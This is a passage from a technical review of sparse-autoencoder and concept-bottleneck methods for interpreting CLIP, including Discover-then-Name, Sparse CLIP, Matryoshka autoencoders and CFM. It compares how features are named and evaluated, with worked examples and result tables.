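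Byrman and colleagues then tried to repair the method by improving how it aligns features with their names, and tested the extended model in their own user study. Participants found its concepts more interpretable, and the difference was statistically significant, but the classifier became slightly less accurate. A small improvement can be significant if enough people rate enough features, so the user study is stronger evidence that interpretability improved than of how much it improved.

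### Correcting the name or changing the feature

There are two ways to make a feature agree with its name. One can look for a better word, which leaves the feature and the classifier as they were, or one can change the feature until it fits the word it has. A simple form of the latter would continue training the autoencoder with an extra term in the loss:

L = ‖â − a‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + μ Σ (1 − cos(p, t))

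The sum runs over all features, p is a feature's dictionary vector, t is the text embedding of its name, and μ sets how strongly the vectors move towards the word embeddings. When μ is zero, this is the ordinary autoencoder. When μ is very large, every dictionary vector points in exactly the same direction as a word embedding, so the dictionary becomes a list of word embeddings, much like SpLiCE's. Between these extremes, μ determines how much of what the autoencoder discovered is kept.

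In the bridge example, suppose the extra term moves the arch feature from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0.9, 0.44, 0). Its cosine with "bridge" rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so the name seems to fit better. But its cosine with "arch bridge" falls from 0.96 to 0.89, so "bridge" is now the nearest name even in a vocabulary that includes "arch bridge". If the suspension feature moves to (0.9, −0.44, 0) in the same way, the cosine between the two features rises from 0.28 to 0.61. Training towards the words has begun to merge the two kinds of bridge that the autoencoder had found. This leaves a classifier less information for telling them apart, which is one way that alignment could reduce accuracy.

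Whether the new name is more accurate depends on the encoder, which alone determines which images activate a feature. If only the dictionary vectors change, the feature activates on the same images as before. The cosine improves but the name is no more accurate, so evaluating the method by cosine would be misleading. If the encoder changes too, the feature may start to respond to bridges of every kind. "Bridge" is then an accurate name, but for a different feature from the one the autoencoder found. Mechanistic CBM makes a similar trade-off when it trains new units on a language model's labels.

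This is why the user study by Byrman and colleagues is stronger evidence than a rise in cosine would be. People rated the concepts, and people don't match words to pictures the way CLIP does. Their ratings showed that the concepts became more interpretable, but this is still compatible with both readings, since a feature that has turned into a general bridge detector is easy to interpret.

Comparing the images that activate each feature before and after alignment would show whether alignment corrected the feature's name or replaced the feature. Alignment corrected the name if the images are nearly the same and people now accept the name, and it replaced the feature if the images have changed. The small loss of accuracy suggests that the extended model kept most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but this evidence is indirect, because accuracy can stay high after a large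 change in the concepts when class information leaks through the scores.

For someone who wants to know what CLIP has learned, the original feature with an accurate label is more useful than a replacement, even if the label is "no good word found". Nearest-word naming could leave a feature unnamed when its cosine similarity to the nearest word falls below a threshold, as Rao and colleagues did for the SUN test, but cosines are hard to compare between features.

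### Naming a feature by the words that activate it

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the step from an image vector to a word by building the features into CLIP itself. They add a ReLU after the last layer of each encoder and lengthen the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296. There is no separate autoencoder, and so no decoder from which to take a dictionary vector. They keep CLIP's loss and train on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In the version they used to study the features, an ImageNet picture activates about 340 of the 55,296 on average.

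Because every text passes through the same kind of layer, each feature has an activation for words as well as for pictures. Apart from a scaling factor, the similarity between an image and a word is

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

where z₁ is the first feature's activation on the image and w₁ its activation on the word. No term can be negative, so an image and a word are similar only to the extent that they activate the same features. Qin and colleagues name a feature by the words that activate it most, in other words those with the highest w. In Discover-then-Name the product p · t between dictionary vector and word plays the same part. The difference is that Sparse CLIP's training fits z and w to each other on all 2.2 billion image-text pairs, while the autoencoder of Rao and colleagues never sees a word and agrees with the text only as far as CLIP's geometry allows.

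One could try the same thing on an ordinary CLIP by passing word embeddings through the image autoencoder's encoder and noting which features they activate. The modality gap makes this doubtful, since the encoder's thresholds were fitted to image embeddings, which lie in a different region from word embeddings. Training the autoencoder on both images and texts isn't an easy fix, because it tends to produce a split dictionary, with separate features for images and texts. Qin and colleagues checked Sparse CLIP for such a split and found that features responding to both dominated, even after only 1% of training.

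Their vocabulary has 98,619 words, nearly five times as many as that of Rao and colleagues. It combines the same 20,000 common words with the first word of every synonym set in WordNet, a large dictionary database. They then compared each feature's strongest words with its strongest pictures among 80,000 images and found that they agreed closely for most features. A "dog" feature responds to the word and to photographs of dogs, abstract logos and written text. Another seems to respond only to David Beckham.

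A single word would misname some other features too. One feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it are mostly the names of cities. Qin and colleagues call it "British", which is obvious to a person reading the whole list, but a rule that takes only the strongest word would probably name it after a city. They report the same pattern for many geographical concepts. Town names also appear in Discover-then-Name's explanation of a crosswalk, which suggests that printing the five nearest words for each feature instead of one would be an easy improvement there. For the arch feature above, "arch bridge, bridge, prague" would be far more informative than "prague" alone.

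Another feature, named "dog rose", responds to both the flower and rose hips, so its name is only partly accurate. Early in training it responded to red fruits and assorted creatures, then mainly to rose hips, and it began responding to the flower last.

Qin and colleagues support their names with examples like these and give no score for name accuracy. They do measure consistency, using a score called clarity. This is the average similarity between all the images that activate a feature, computed with OpenAI's original CLIP and averaged over features. On ImageNet, clarity was 0.56 for Sparse CLIP and 0.52 for two published autoencoders of CLIP, against 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. Unlike the user study of Rao and colleagues, clarity covers weakly activating images as well as the strongest ones. But no person judged the images, and a feature's images can be similar to each other even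 when its name is wrong.

Sparse CLIP also lost little performance in exchange for its readable features. It averaged 75.1% over six benchmarks of zero-shot classification, the same as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, although it found the right image for a caption less often (41.8% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues suspect this is because it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several things. They also caution that what they learn from their sparse models doesn't carry over directly to existing versions of CLIP. This limits the comparison with Discover-then-Name, which tries to name the features of an existing model, while the words that activate a feature in Sparse CLIP describe a new one.

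## Whether the discovered features belong to the model

Rao and colleagues claim that Discover-then-Name "uses concepts already known to the model". This is informative only if the features reflect how CLIP itself divides up images. It isn't enough that a feature's only input is CLIP's embedding, because that is also true of a unit with random weights, whose output isn't a concept CLIP has learned. If the features do reflect CLIP's own divisions, a second autoencoder trained on the same CLIP should find mostly the same ones, even with different training images, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or random starting values.

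### Several dictionaries for the same embeddings

A small example gives a reason for doubt. Suppose that CLIP represents ten colours and ten shapes by 20 perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that the embedding of a red circle is the sum of "red" and "circle". A dictionary of 20 features, one for each colour and shape, rebuilds this embedding exactly from two features with an activation of 1 each. The L1 penalty is then 2λ. A dictionary of 100 features could have one for every combination instead. Its "red circle" feature rebuilds the embedding alone, with an activation of √2, and the penalty is only 1.41λ. (Autoencoders normally keep dictionary vectors at length 1. Otherwise long vectors with tiny activations would make the penalty meaningless.)

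Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower for the combinations, even though the embeddings were built from separate colours and shapes. If the dictionary has room for only 20 features, separate colours and shapes are the better solution. The size of the dictionary therefore determines whether "red" appears as a concept. Nearest-word naming wouldn't reveal the difference, because the "red circle" vector has a cosine of 0.71 with both "red" and "circle" and would be named after one of them.

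Training images matter for a similar reason. If every circle in the training set is red, the colour and the shape always appear together, and a single feature for both gives a lower loss than two.

The random seed, which sets the starting values, probably matters most for rare concepts. Suppose a dictionary has 50 features left for 100 rare concepts, each of which would lower the loss equally. The starting values determine which 50 it learns, and two runs that pick independently would share about 25. A common concept lowers the loss on so many images that every run should learn it. Matching the dictionary vectors of several runs would show which features appear in all of them. Rao and colleagues didn't vary the seed in their search for the best settings.

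### A dictionary chosen for its copies

Rao and colleagues judged their dictionaries by how well CLIP could classify ImageNet from the reconstructed embeddings. The best-scoring dictionary for the ResNet-50 had the weakest sparsity penalty and the largest size they tried, so a weaker penalty or a larger dictionary might have scored higher.

This is what one would expect from the criterion, since a weaker penalty gives closer copies, which usually classify better. The criterion would ideally select a useless autoencoder that uses two hidden units for each of CLIP's raw coordinates. For the ResNet-50, that takes 2,048 hidden units, and even the smallest dictionary in the search had that many.

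The search evidently stopped well short of this, because raters in the user study found the features much more consistent than CLIP's own neurons. But they saw only features from the winning dictionary. A dictionary trained with a stronger penalty might have had more recognisable features but less accurate reconstructions, and the criterion would have rejected it.

Rao and colleagues also tried picking a separate dictionary for each dataset, based on how well the final classifier did. On the ResNet-50, this raised accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and 1.7 points on CIFAR100. They reasonably take these small gains as a sign that one dictionary can serve every task. The small gains also mean that accuracy barely differs between dictionaries, so it can't show which one contains CLIP's own concepts.

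### Matryoshka autoencoders

The L1 penalty makes activations too small. If the correct activation of a feature is s, the loss (s − z)² + λz is lowest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, an activation that should be 0.5 becomes 0.45, and a faint concept that should have an activation of 0.04 gets zero. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest activations for each image, but they then use as many features for a picture of empty sky as for a picture of a crowded market.

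In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek use a design named after Russian nesting dolls, the Matryoshka autoencoder. During training it makes several copies of each embedding, one from the 64 strongest features, one from the 128 strongest, and so on, doubling until the copy uses the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all the copies:

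L = α₁‖a − â₁‖² + α₂‖a − â₂‖² + …

The first copy must be as accurate as 64 features allow, so the strongest features should capture the coarse content of the picture, and later copies add detail. The weights α can be equal, or larger for the copies that use fewer features. After training, the limits no longer apply, and every positive activation is used.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the designs on a version of CLIP with 768-dimensional embeddings, using 6,144 features and training on CC3M. They also counted how many features had a trustworthy name. A name counted as trustworthy if the feature's cosine similarity with that word was above 0.42, if it was at least twice the similarity with the next-closest word, and if no other feature matched the word better.

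| Autoencoder | Features off on an average ImageNet picture | Variance missing from the copy | Features that pass the name checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.001 | 55.3% | 0.2% | 8 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.4% | 29 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 125 |
| Matryoshka, larger weights on small copies | 82.9% | 0.7% | 140 |
| Top-k, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 134 |
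| Top-k, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 238 |

(The figures in the second column for top-k are approximate at best. With 64 of 6,144 features on, 99% should be off.)

With equal weights, the Matryoshka design reconstructs the embedding as accurately as the weakest L1 penalty does, with far fewer features active. But even the sparser of the two Matryoshka versions has about 1,050 active features per picture, far more than anyone would read. Following earlier work on language models, Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute low activations to reconstruction rather than meaning. If they are right, many of these features serve only to make the reconstruction accurate.

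The last column bears more directly on Discover-then-Name, which uses an L1 penalty and chose its dictionary for the quality of its copies. Of the two L1 autoencoders, the one with better copies had 8 features with a trustworthy name and the other had 29. These counts shouldn't be taken literally. The vocabulary includes "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a perfect feature for blue would fail the second check because the runner-up word fits almost as well. Zaigrajew and colleagues say the vocabulary rules out firm conclusions. But the same CLIP and the same training images gave 8 such features or 238, depending on the autoencoder.

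Larger dictionaries didn't help. In the sparser Matryoshka version, 140 of 6,144 features passed, 132 of 12,288 and 121 of 24,576. The colour and shape example suggests one explanation, that the extra features stand for combinations no single word describes. There is a little evidence that allowing few features per picture has this effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues looked at exceptionally strong activations (above 15) on ImageNet pictures. In the autoencoder that allows 32 features per picture, only 6 of 113 such activations came from features that had passed the checks. With 256 features allowed, 8 of 12 did. They suspect that the stricter autoencoder had packed several concepts into one feature, though these numbers are small.

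An autoencoder's features also depend on its training data, even though CLIP embeds images and captions in the same space. A Matryoshka autoencoder with equal weights, trained on CC3M's images, left 0.2% of the variance unexplained in image embeddings and 2.6% in caption embeddings. One trained on the captions left 0.1% unexplained in caption embeddings and 1.5% in image embeddings.

### The plane in the bus station

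Rao and colleagues suspect that a false association in CLIP activated the "plane" feature on a picture of an indoor bus station. The top concept for a picture of a lagoon with no canoe was "canoeing". They leave open whether CLIP or their own model learned this association.

Someone auditing CLIP needs to know whether a false association comes from CLIP or from the autoencoder. Let h be the direction for large halls and p the direction for planes, both of length 1 and perpendicular. CLIP might embed an empty hall as h + 0.5p, because captions of such halls often mention flights. A clean plane feature then has an activation of 0.5 on the hall, and the false association comes from CLIP. Or CLIP might embed the hall as h alone, while the halls in the autoencoder's training images nearly always appear with planes. The autoencoder could then learn one feature for both, with the dictionary vector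 (h + p)/√2, and nearest-word naming could call it "plane". Its activation on the empty hall is 0.71 before the bias. CLIP's embedding doesn't contain the false association in this second case, but the explanation lists "plane" in both.

The two would be easy to tell apart. If CLIP itself associates halls with planes, it should embed the empty hall closer to the word "plane" than it does other large buildings. Rao and colleagues leave this kind of investigation to future research.

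### Whether a concept is one direction

All of these autoencoders assume that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the embedding space, whatever else is in the picture. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that attempts to interpret vision embeddings often make this assumption, and tests whether it holds across groups of images that look nothing alike. It reports "fragmented linearity", although newer vision encoders come closer to having one direction per concept. If three apples and three dots shift an embedding in different directions, an autoencoder would need a separate feature for each. A feature learned from web photographs might then miss the same concept in drawings or medical scans.

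Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) are more encouraging in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and three related models, and these reconstructed the embeddings better than other methods of finding linear features and were also the sparsest. A sparse set of directions is therefore a good summary of these embeddings. But all the methods compared look for directions, so the comparison can't show whether directions are the right thing to look for.

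A feature can also have a single clear meaning without being one of CLIP's own concepts. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, argue that autoencoder features suit interpretation and control better than a model's raw units, which agrees with what the raters in Discover-then-Name found. In the colour and shape example, however, "red circle" is as clear as "red", so a test of clarity would accept either dictionary.

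### A dictionary of image patches

Rao and colleagues hoped that more data, a larger dictionary and a better vocabulary would bring out finer concepts, such as the parts of a bird. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) pursue part of this plan in *CFM*, short for "concept foundation model". Rao and Schiele worked on both CFM and Discover-then-Name.

The main change is that CFM describes parts of an image. Its version of CLIP divides an image into 196 square patches and produces a vector for each. Discover-then-Name uses only a single embedding of the whole image, which combines a beak with the rest of the bird and the tree behind it. CFM trains its autoencoder on about two billion patch vectors from CC12M, a collection of web images. The autoencoder has 8,192 features, and on average 12 are active per patch.

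It also uses a Matryoshka loss, but nests features by their order in the dictionary instead of by activation strength. Wittenmayer and colleagues divide the features into six groups. The first group, of about 65 features, has to rebuild the patch vector on its own, the first two groups have to rebuild it together, and so on. The early groups therefore learn broad concepts and the later ones add detail. They link concepts by checking how often one feature is active on the patches where another is. If "motor car" is active on at least 75% of the patches with "alloy wheels" (counting strong activations more), it becomes the parent of "alloy wheels".

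The resulting dictionary has much finer concepts than Rao and colleagues had found. Under "motor car" there is a concept for alloy wheels, and under that a feature for the rim. Wittenmayer and colleagues also measured how closely the region where a feature is active matches a region that people had outlined and labelled, taking the best feature for each label. On a dataset of everyday scenes the overlap was 44.5%, compared with at most 20.0% for Discover-then-Name and the Matryoshka autoencoder of Zaigrajew and colleagues. The features of these two methods have no location, so a separate method had to trace them back to the pixels.

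The evidence that people can recognise the features is also much broader than it was in 2024. Wittenmayer and colleagues sampled 908 features and asked five paid raters about each, mixing in 92 random groups of images to catch careless answers. The raters judged more than half of the features mostly or completely consistent. In a second test, a multimodal model lists the concepts in a feature's images, and the feature gets a higher score the more mixed the list is. CLIP's raw units scored 0.926 and CFM's features scored 0.869, or 0.814 when the multimodal model saw only the regions where the feature was active.

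The names improved too, partly because the vocabulary adds tens of thousands of words and phrases to the original 20,000 words. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judged whether each of a photograph's ten strongest concepts was present in it. CFM's names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones, compared with 20.4 points for Discover-then-Name and 26.2 for the autoencoder of Zaigrajew and colleagues. Some names are still wrong. Wittenmayer and colleagues mention near misses such as "accessory fruit", and textures or shapes that have no word of their own and are named after a similar-looking object, such as "pigs knuckles".

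When Wittenmayer and colleagues named one fine-grained feature by its nearest word, they got "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, although the feature's pictures showed baked potatoes. When they added the dictionary vector of the parent feature, "potatoes", and the autoencoder's bias to the feature's own vector, the nearest name became "baked potato". In a nested dictionary, a late feature only has to supply what the earlier ones leave out. This feature's vector is therefore a correction to another feature, and it would be different if the autoencoder had stored "potatoes" differently. That makes it hard to see the vector as something CLIP already contained.

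CFM's features also describe a modified CLIP. The patch vectors are noisy, so Wittenmayer and colleagues first average each one with those of similar patches. They use DINO, a separate vision model trained only on images, to judge which patches are similar. Without this step, the score for how reliably a feature picks out the same labelled part across images fell from 15.4 to 11.8, and accuracy at outlining objects fell from 41.4 to 28.3. Some of the dictionary's structure therefore comes from DINO. This is no problem for explaining a classifier built on the averaged vectors, but it makes CFM less useful for learning what ordinary CLIP represents.

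Their most telling experiment keeps the smoothed CLIP vectors and replaces only the autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | ImageNet accuracy | Outlining objects | Same part across images (higher is better) | Mixing of parts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 78.8 | 41.4 | 15.4 | 0.338 |
| L1 penalty | 77.4 | 41.3 | 2.8 | 0.688 |

The two dictionaries are almost equally useful for the tasks, but the features in one follow recognisable parts and those in the other mostly don't. They can't both be the list of CLIP's concepts. The Matryoshka features' better scores are a good reason to prefer them for explanations, but the scores measure agreement with parts that people labelled, and CLIP might divide images differently.

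Using patches should also reduce false associations, since a hall and a plane rarely occupy the same patch. Wittenmayer and colleagues say that it does, but their list of naming failures still includes spurious correlations, possibly because this type of CLIP exchanges information between patches in every layer. The vector for a patch of an empty hall may therefore still contain some information about planes.

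CFM doesn't show whether a much larger dictionary would remove the remaining gaps. It has as many features as the ResNet-50 dictionary of 2024, and Wittenmayer and colleagues leave training on web-scale data to future work. They compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 features, and the larger ones classified better but scored worse on a measure of how consistently each feature marks the same thing. In versions trained on ImageNet, doubling the dictionary from 8,000 to 16,000 features raised the number that never activated from 6 to 472. The standard CFM dictionary also accounts for only about 73% of the variance in patch vectors not seen in training, so a concept that CLIP represents in the other 27% would be missing from every explanation.

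## Whether discovered concepts classify better than proposed ones

Rao and colleagues compared Discover-then-Name with several bottlenecks that start from proposed concepts. The table shows the percentage of test images each method classified correctly using CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Method | Source of the concepts | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | none | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
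| Discover-then-Name | autoencoder | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| CDM | proposed | 72.2 | 52.7 | 86.5 | 67.6 |
| LaBo | proposed | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| LF-CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) | proposed | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |

Discover-then-Name was the best bottleneck on ImageNet and Places365, where it came within half a point of the linear probe. On the small images of both CIFAR datasets, it lost to LaBo, which gets its concepts from a language model. LaBo led by 1.6 points on CIFAR100. CDM also beat Discover-then-Name on CIFAR100, but only by 0.1 points, or ten of the 10,000 test images. With ViT-B/16, a stronger version of CLIP, Discover-then-Name beat the three other bottlenecks on every dataset, though its lead over CDM on ImageNet was only 0.2 points.

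Discover-then-Name had its largest lead over CDM on Places365 with ViT-B/16, where it reached 55.1% against 52.6%. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the many ordinary objects in pictures of scenes, which their dictionary probably covers better than the animal body parts that matter in ImageNet and CIFAR10. Results for the 200 bird species support this explanation. Gong and colleagues report 68.4% for Discover-then-Name with the same ResNet-50, 72.3% for CDM and 72.1% for a linear probe.

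This is a good result for a dictionary that wasn't built for any of these tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discovering concepts. Each baseline used its own concept list, and the CDM figures come from the CDM paper. The methods also differ in how many concepts they use. LF-CBM keeps only 25 to 35 concepts per class, while Rao and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on held-out images.

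### Why accuracy near the probe is weak evidence

If someone replaced all 8,192 names in Discover-then-Name with random words, its accuracy would stay the same, because the classifier uses only the activations. Accuracy therefore can't test the names. It is also a poor test of the features. A linear probe scores a class by v · a, where a is the image's embedding and v the class's weights. Since the autoencoder rebuilds a from its dictionary vectors p, apart from a constant

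v · a ≈ z₁ (v · p₁) + z₂ (v · p₂) + …

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations. A classifier can therefore imitate the probe by giving each feature the weight v · p. How well this works depends on how accurate the reconstruction is, and Rao and colleagues chose their dictionary for that. The argument holds whether or not p₁ stands for anything a person would recognise. Even the useless autoencoder with two hidden units per coordinate would let a classifier match the probe exactly.

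Gong and colleagues rebuild each embedding from hundreds of phrases. When they compared the rebuilt embeddings with the class names, without training a classifier, they classified 69.73% of images correctly on average over 11 datasets, versus 69.69% for CLIP's original embeddings. After training, their bottleneck got 86.97% and a linear probe got 87.38%. The reconstruction is evidently almost perfect, but a long enough list of phrases can achieve that whatever the phrases mean.

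Proposed concepts have the same weakness. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call it the linearity problem. In many recent bottlenecks, one linear layer turns the embedding into concept scores and a second turns the scores into classes. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a = W a

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, a₁ and a₂, and a probe scores "lemon" as 3a₁ + a₂. Suppose also that the concept layer W_c scores two irrelevant concepts, "jurisprudentes" and "fifth", as a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. If the classifier W_f gives them weights of 2 and 1, the lemon score is 2(a₁ + a₂) + (a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ + a₂, the same as the probe's. The lemon score would then be explained mostly by "jurisprudentes".

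Tapli and colleagues built linear bottlenecks from two lists of concepts, one of terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and one of randomly generated strings such as "yeoxs". With either list, the bottlenecks classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and changing the concepts made almost no difference to accuracy.

Adding a ReLU between two layers of the concept encoder keeps their matrices from merging into one. With this change, accuracy with random strings was about 25 points lower than with concepts from GPT-3, and it varied more over ten training runs. The list of concepts now affected accuracy, but even random strings did far better than the 1% expected from guessing.

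A ReLU doesn't by itself force predictions to pass through the concepts, although Tapli and colleagues say it does. A classifier can recover a coordinate x from two ReLU units, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Discover-then-Name has a ReLU, for example, and its classifier can still imitate the probe. Conversely, a purely linear bottleneck can't imitate every probe if its classifier may use only a few concepts per class. The lemon example needed two concepts for two coordinates, and an embedding with 1,024 coordinates would generally need about 1,024 concepts.

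The extra layer lowers accuracy. With relevant concepts, the non-linear bottleneck classified 82.3% of ImageNet100 correctly, while a linear probe on the same ResNet-50 reached 91.3%. Tapli and colleagues recovered part of the difference with distillation, adding a loss term that pushes the bottleneck's class scores toward the probe's. This raised accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365, still well below the probe's 47.3% there. They caution that the distilled models still need testing for leakage, which the probe's class scores could well introduce.

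### Scoring a list before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a concept list before training a bottleneck. A vision-language model, in their case one called SAIL, scores each image on every concept. They standardise the scores, keep the 100 highest for each image and use a softmax to turn them into shares s that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares is

H = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + …)

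It is 0 if one concept has the whole share and log 100, or 4.61, if all 100 have equal shares. Lower is better, assuming a good explanation relies on a few concepts. In the table, the lists written for the dataset come from GPT-3, except for the birds, which use human-labelled attributes.

| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Birds | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the dataset | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
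| Roman law terms | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally strong concepts. For Places365, this gives about 22 concepts with the relevant list and 96 with random strings. For the birds, it gives 74 with the attributes and 89 with Roman law, a small difference given that the attributes identify the species well. One likely reason is that many birds share many of the attributes, so the scores are spread out even when every concept is relevant.

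The measure can show that a list of concepts doesn't fit a set of pictures, but it isn't suitable for comparing proposed and discovered concepts. A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep few features active, so its activations would have low entropy even if the features meant nothing. Tapli and colleagues apply the measure only to proposed concepts, and they warn that scores from different vision-language models aren't comparable.

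### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Limiting how many concepts each method can use can make the comparison fairer. De Santis and colleagues report earlier findings that random words can match meaningful concepts when the list is long and the classifier can use all of it. A classifier limited to a few concepts is less able to reconstruct the embedding from them.

The developers of VLG-CBM, a bottleneck from 2024, introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) for this purpose. It is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class:

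NEC = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_C) / C

where C is the number of classes and n₁ the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for the first class. If three classes use 4, 5 and 6 concepts, the NEC is 5. To compare methods, researchers train each one's classifier with several strengths of the weight penalty and compare accuracies at the same NEC.

With few classes, NEC also limits the size of the whole vocabulary. Three classes with an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts in total, however varied the pictures are. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in fields. The class needs concepts for both, but each picture needs only some of them. The researchers therefore count concepts separately for each decision and call this measure the number of contributing concepts (NCC).

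For an image and a class, each concept contributes u, the absolute value of its score times its weight. The contributions are ranked from largest to smallest, and the count κ is the smallest number of them that satisfies

u₍₁₎ + u₍₂₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ × (sum of all contributions)

NCC is the average of κ over all images and all classes. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95, so the counted concepts account for at least 95% of the total. The table shows made-up contributions to "pineapple" for two images.

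| Concept | Pineapples in a field | Peeled slices |
|---|---|---|
| spiky leaves | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| rows of plants | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| scaly rind | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| yellow flesh | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| round slices | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| plate | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| total | 6.10 | 5.75 |

For the field, 95% of the total is 5.80. The two largest contributions add up to 5.00, and the three largest to 5.90, so κ is 3. For the slices, 95% of the total is 5.46 and the two largest add up to 5.50, so κ is 2. The average κ is 2.5, although the class has six non-zero weights and would count as 6 towards the NEC.

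The choice of measure mattered most for the skin lesions, which have only seven classes. With an NEC of 5, Mechanistic CBM used 29 concepts and classified 69.4% of the images correctly. With an NCC of 5, it used 47 concepts and got 72.8%. On ImageNet, the difference in accuracy was one point.

The average covers all classes, so 999 of every 1,000 counts on ImageNet are for incorrect classes. A reader usually wants an explanation of the predicted class, and that explanation could be longer than the average. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can average over the predicted class alone.

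### Results at the same length

De Santis and colleagues compared Mechanistic CBM with three other bottlenecks. Mechanistic CBM names autoencoder features from images, then trains a new concept layer on a language model's labels. The columns headed "5" show accuracy in percent at an NCC of 5, and the "mean" columns average the accuracies at NCCs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

| Method | Birds, 5 | Birds, mean | Lesions, 5 | Lesions, mean | ImageNet, 5 | ImageNet, mean |
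|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 72.6 | – | – |
| LF-CBM | 58.1 | 71.1 | 61.4 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Discover-then-Name, ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| Discover-then-Name, ResNet-50 | 38.2 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 54.6 | 46.7 | 57.2 |

Discover-then-Name had the lowest accuracy at an NCC of 5 on all three datasets. De Santis and colleagues suggest that a few general concepts from CLIP may not be enough to predict a class. The other methods had an advantage, though, because their backbones, unlike CLIP, had already been trained on the task. Without a bottleneck, these networks reached 76.7% on the birds, 79.4% on the lesions and 76.2% on ImageNet.

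Other experiments by Tapli and colleagues show how much the backbone matters. With SAIL supplying the concept scores, replacing a ResNet with a stronger image encoder raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 85.6% to 93.6%. Changing the model that supplied the scores made less difference, with accuracy on the ResNet ranging from 85.6% to 90.1%.

The ImageNet result is harder to attribute to the backbone. A linear probe on ViT-B/16 reaches 80.2%, more than one on the ResNet-50 that the other methods used. Discover-then-Name came within a point of that probe with no limit on the number of concepts, but fell to 60.2% at an NCC of 5, so some of its accuracy depends on contributions that a short explanation leaves out. Averaged over longer explanations as well, it reached 70.0%, compared with 69.1% for LF-CBM.

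The modified VLG-CBM is the best comparison for testing where concepts should come from, because it uses proposed concepts on the same backbones as Mechanistic CBM. At an NCC of 5, Mechanistic CBM led by 4.6 points on the birds and 8.2 on the lesions. Better labels could account for some of that lead, because Mechanistic CBM labels images with GPT-4.1 and VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, an object detector. The table has no ImageNet figures for VLG-CBM because labelling ImageNet with Grounding DINO would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.

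When InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1 in Mechanistic CBM, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell to 71.4% on the bird dataset and 67.3% on the lesion dataset, both still above VLG-CBM. On ImageNet it fell to 56.8%, below LF-CBM and the ViT-B/16 version of Discover-then-Name. The advantage on ImageNet therefore depends on a strong model to name and label the concepts, as well as on finding them in the backbone.

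Mechanistic CBM scored higher than VLG-CBM on how well the concept layer predicts its own concepts, with 90% against 62.0% on the birds and 80.6% against 73.4% on the lesions. On the worst tenth of the bird concepts, Mechanistic CBM scored 79.1% and VLG-CBM scored 45.6%, which is worse than chance. The two models' scores rest on different labels, neither from humans, because GPT-4.1 labelled the test images for Mechanistic CBM and Grounding DINO labelled them for VLG-CBM.

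A short explanation doesn't rule out leakage either. The original VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and labels it only in pictures of those classes. If a concept is labelled as present only in pictures of one species, a unit that learns the concept has in effect learned the species. On the birds, the model came close to the backbone's full accuracy with an NCC of just 1.5, even when De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts with meaningless names. They therefore left this version out of their comparison and used Grounding DINO to check every image for every concept. Accuracy with the meaningless names was then much lower at low NCC, though still far above chance.

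### Changing only the source of the concepts

Gong and colleagues ran the most direct test. They changed only the source of the phrases, using their own autoencoder pipeline, a language model given only the class names, or a core set of words from WordNet. They selected phrases from each source with the same algorithm and averaged the accuracy over CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and the bird dataset. The phrases from the autoencoder pipeline gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy was reasonable with 50 phrases and barely improved beyond 300.

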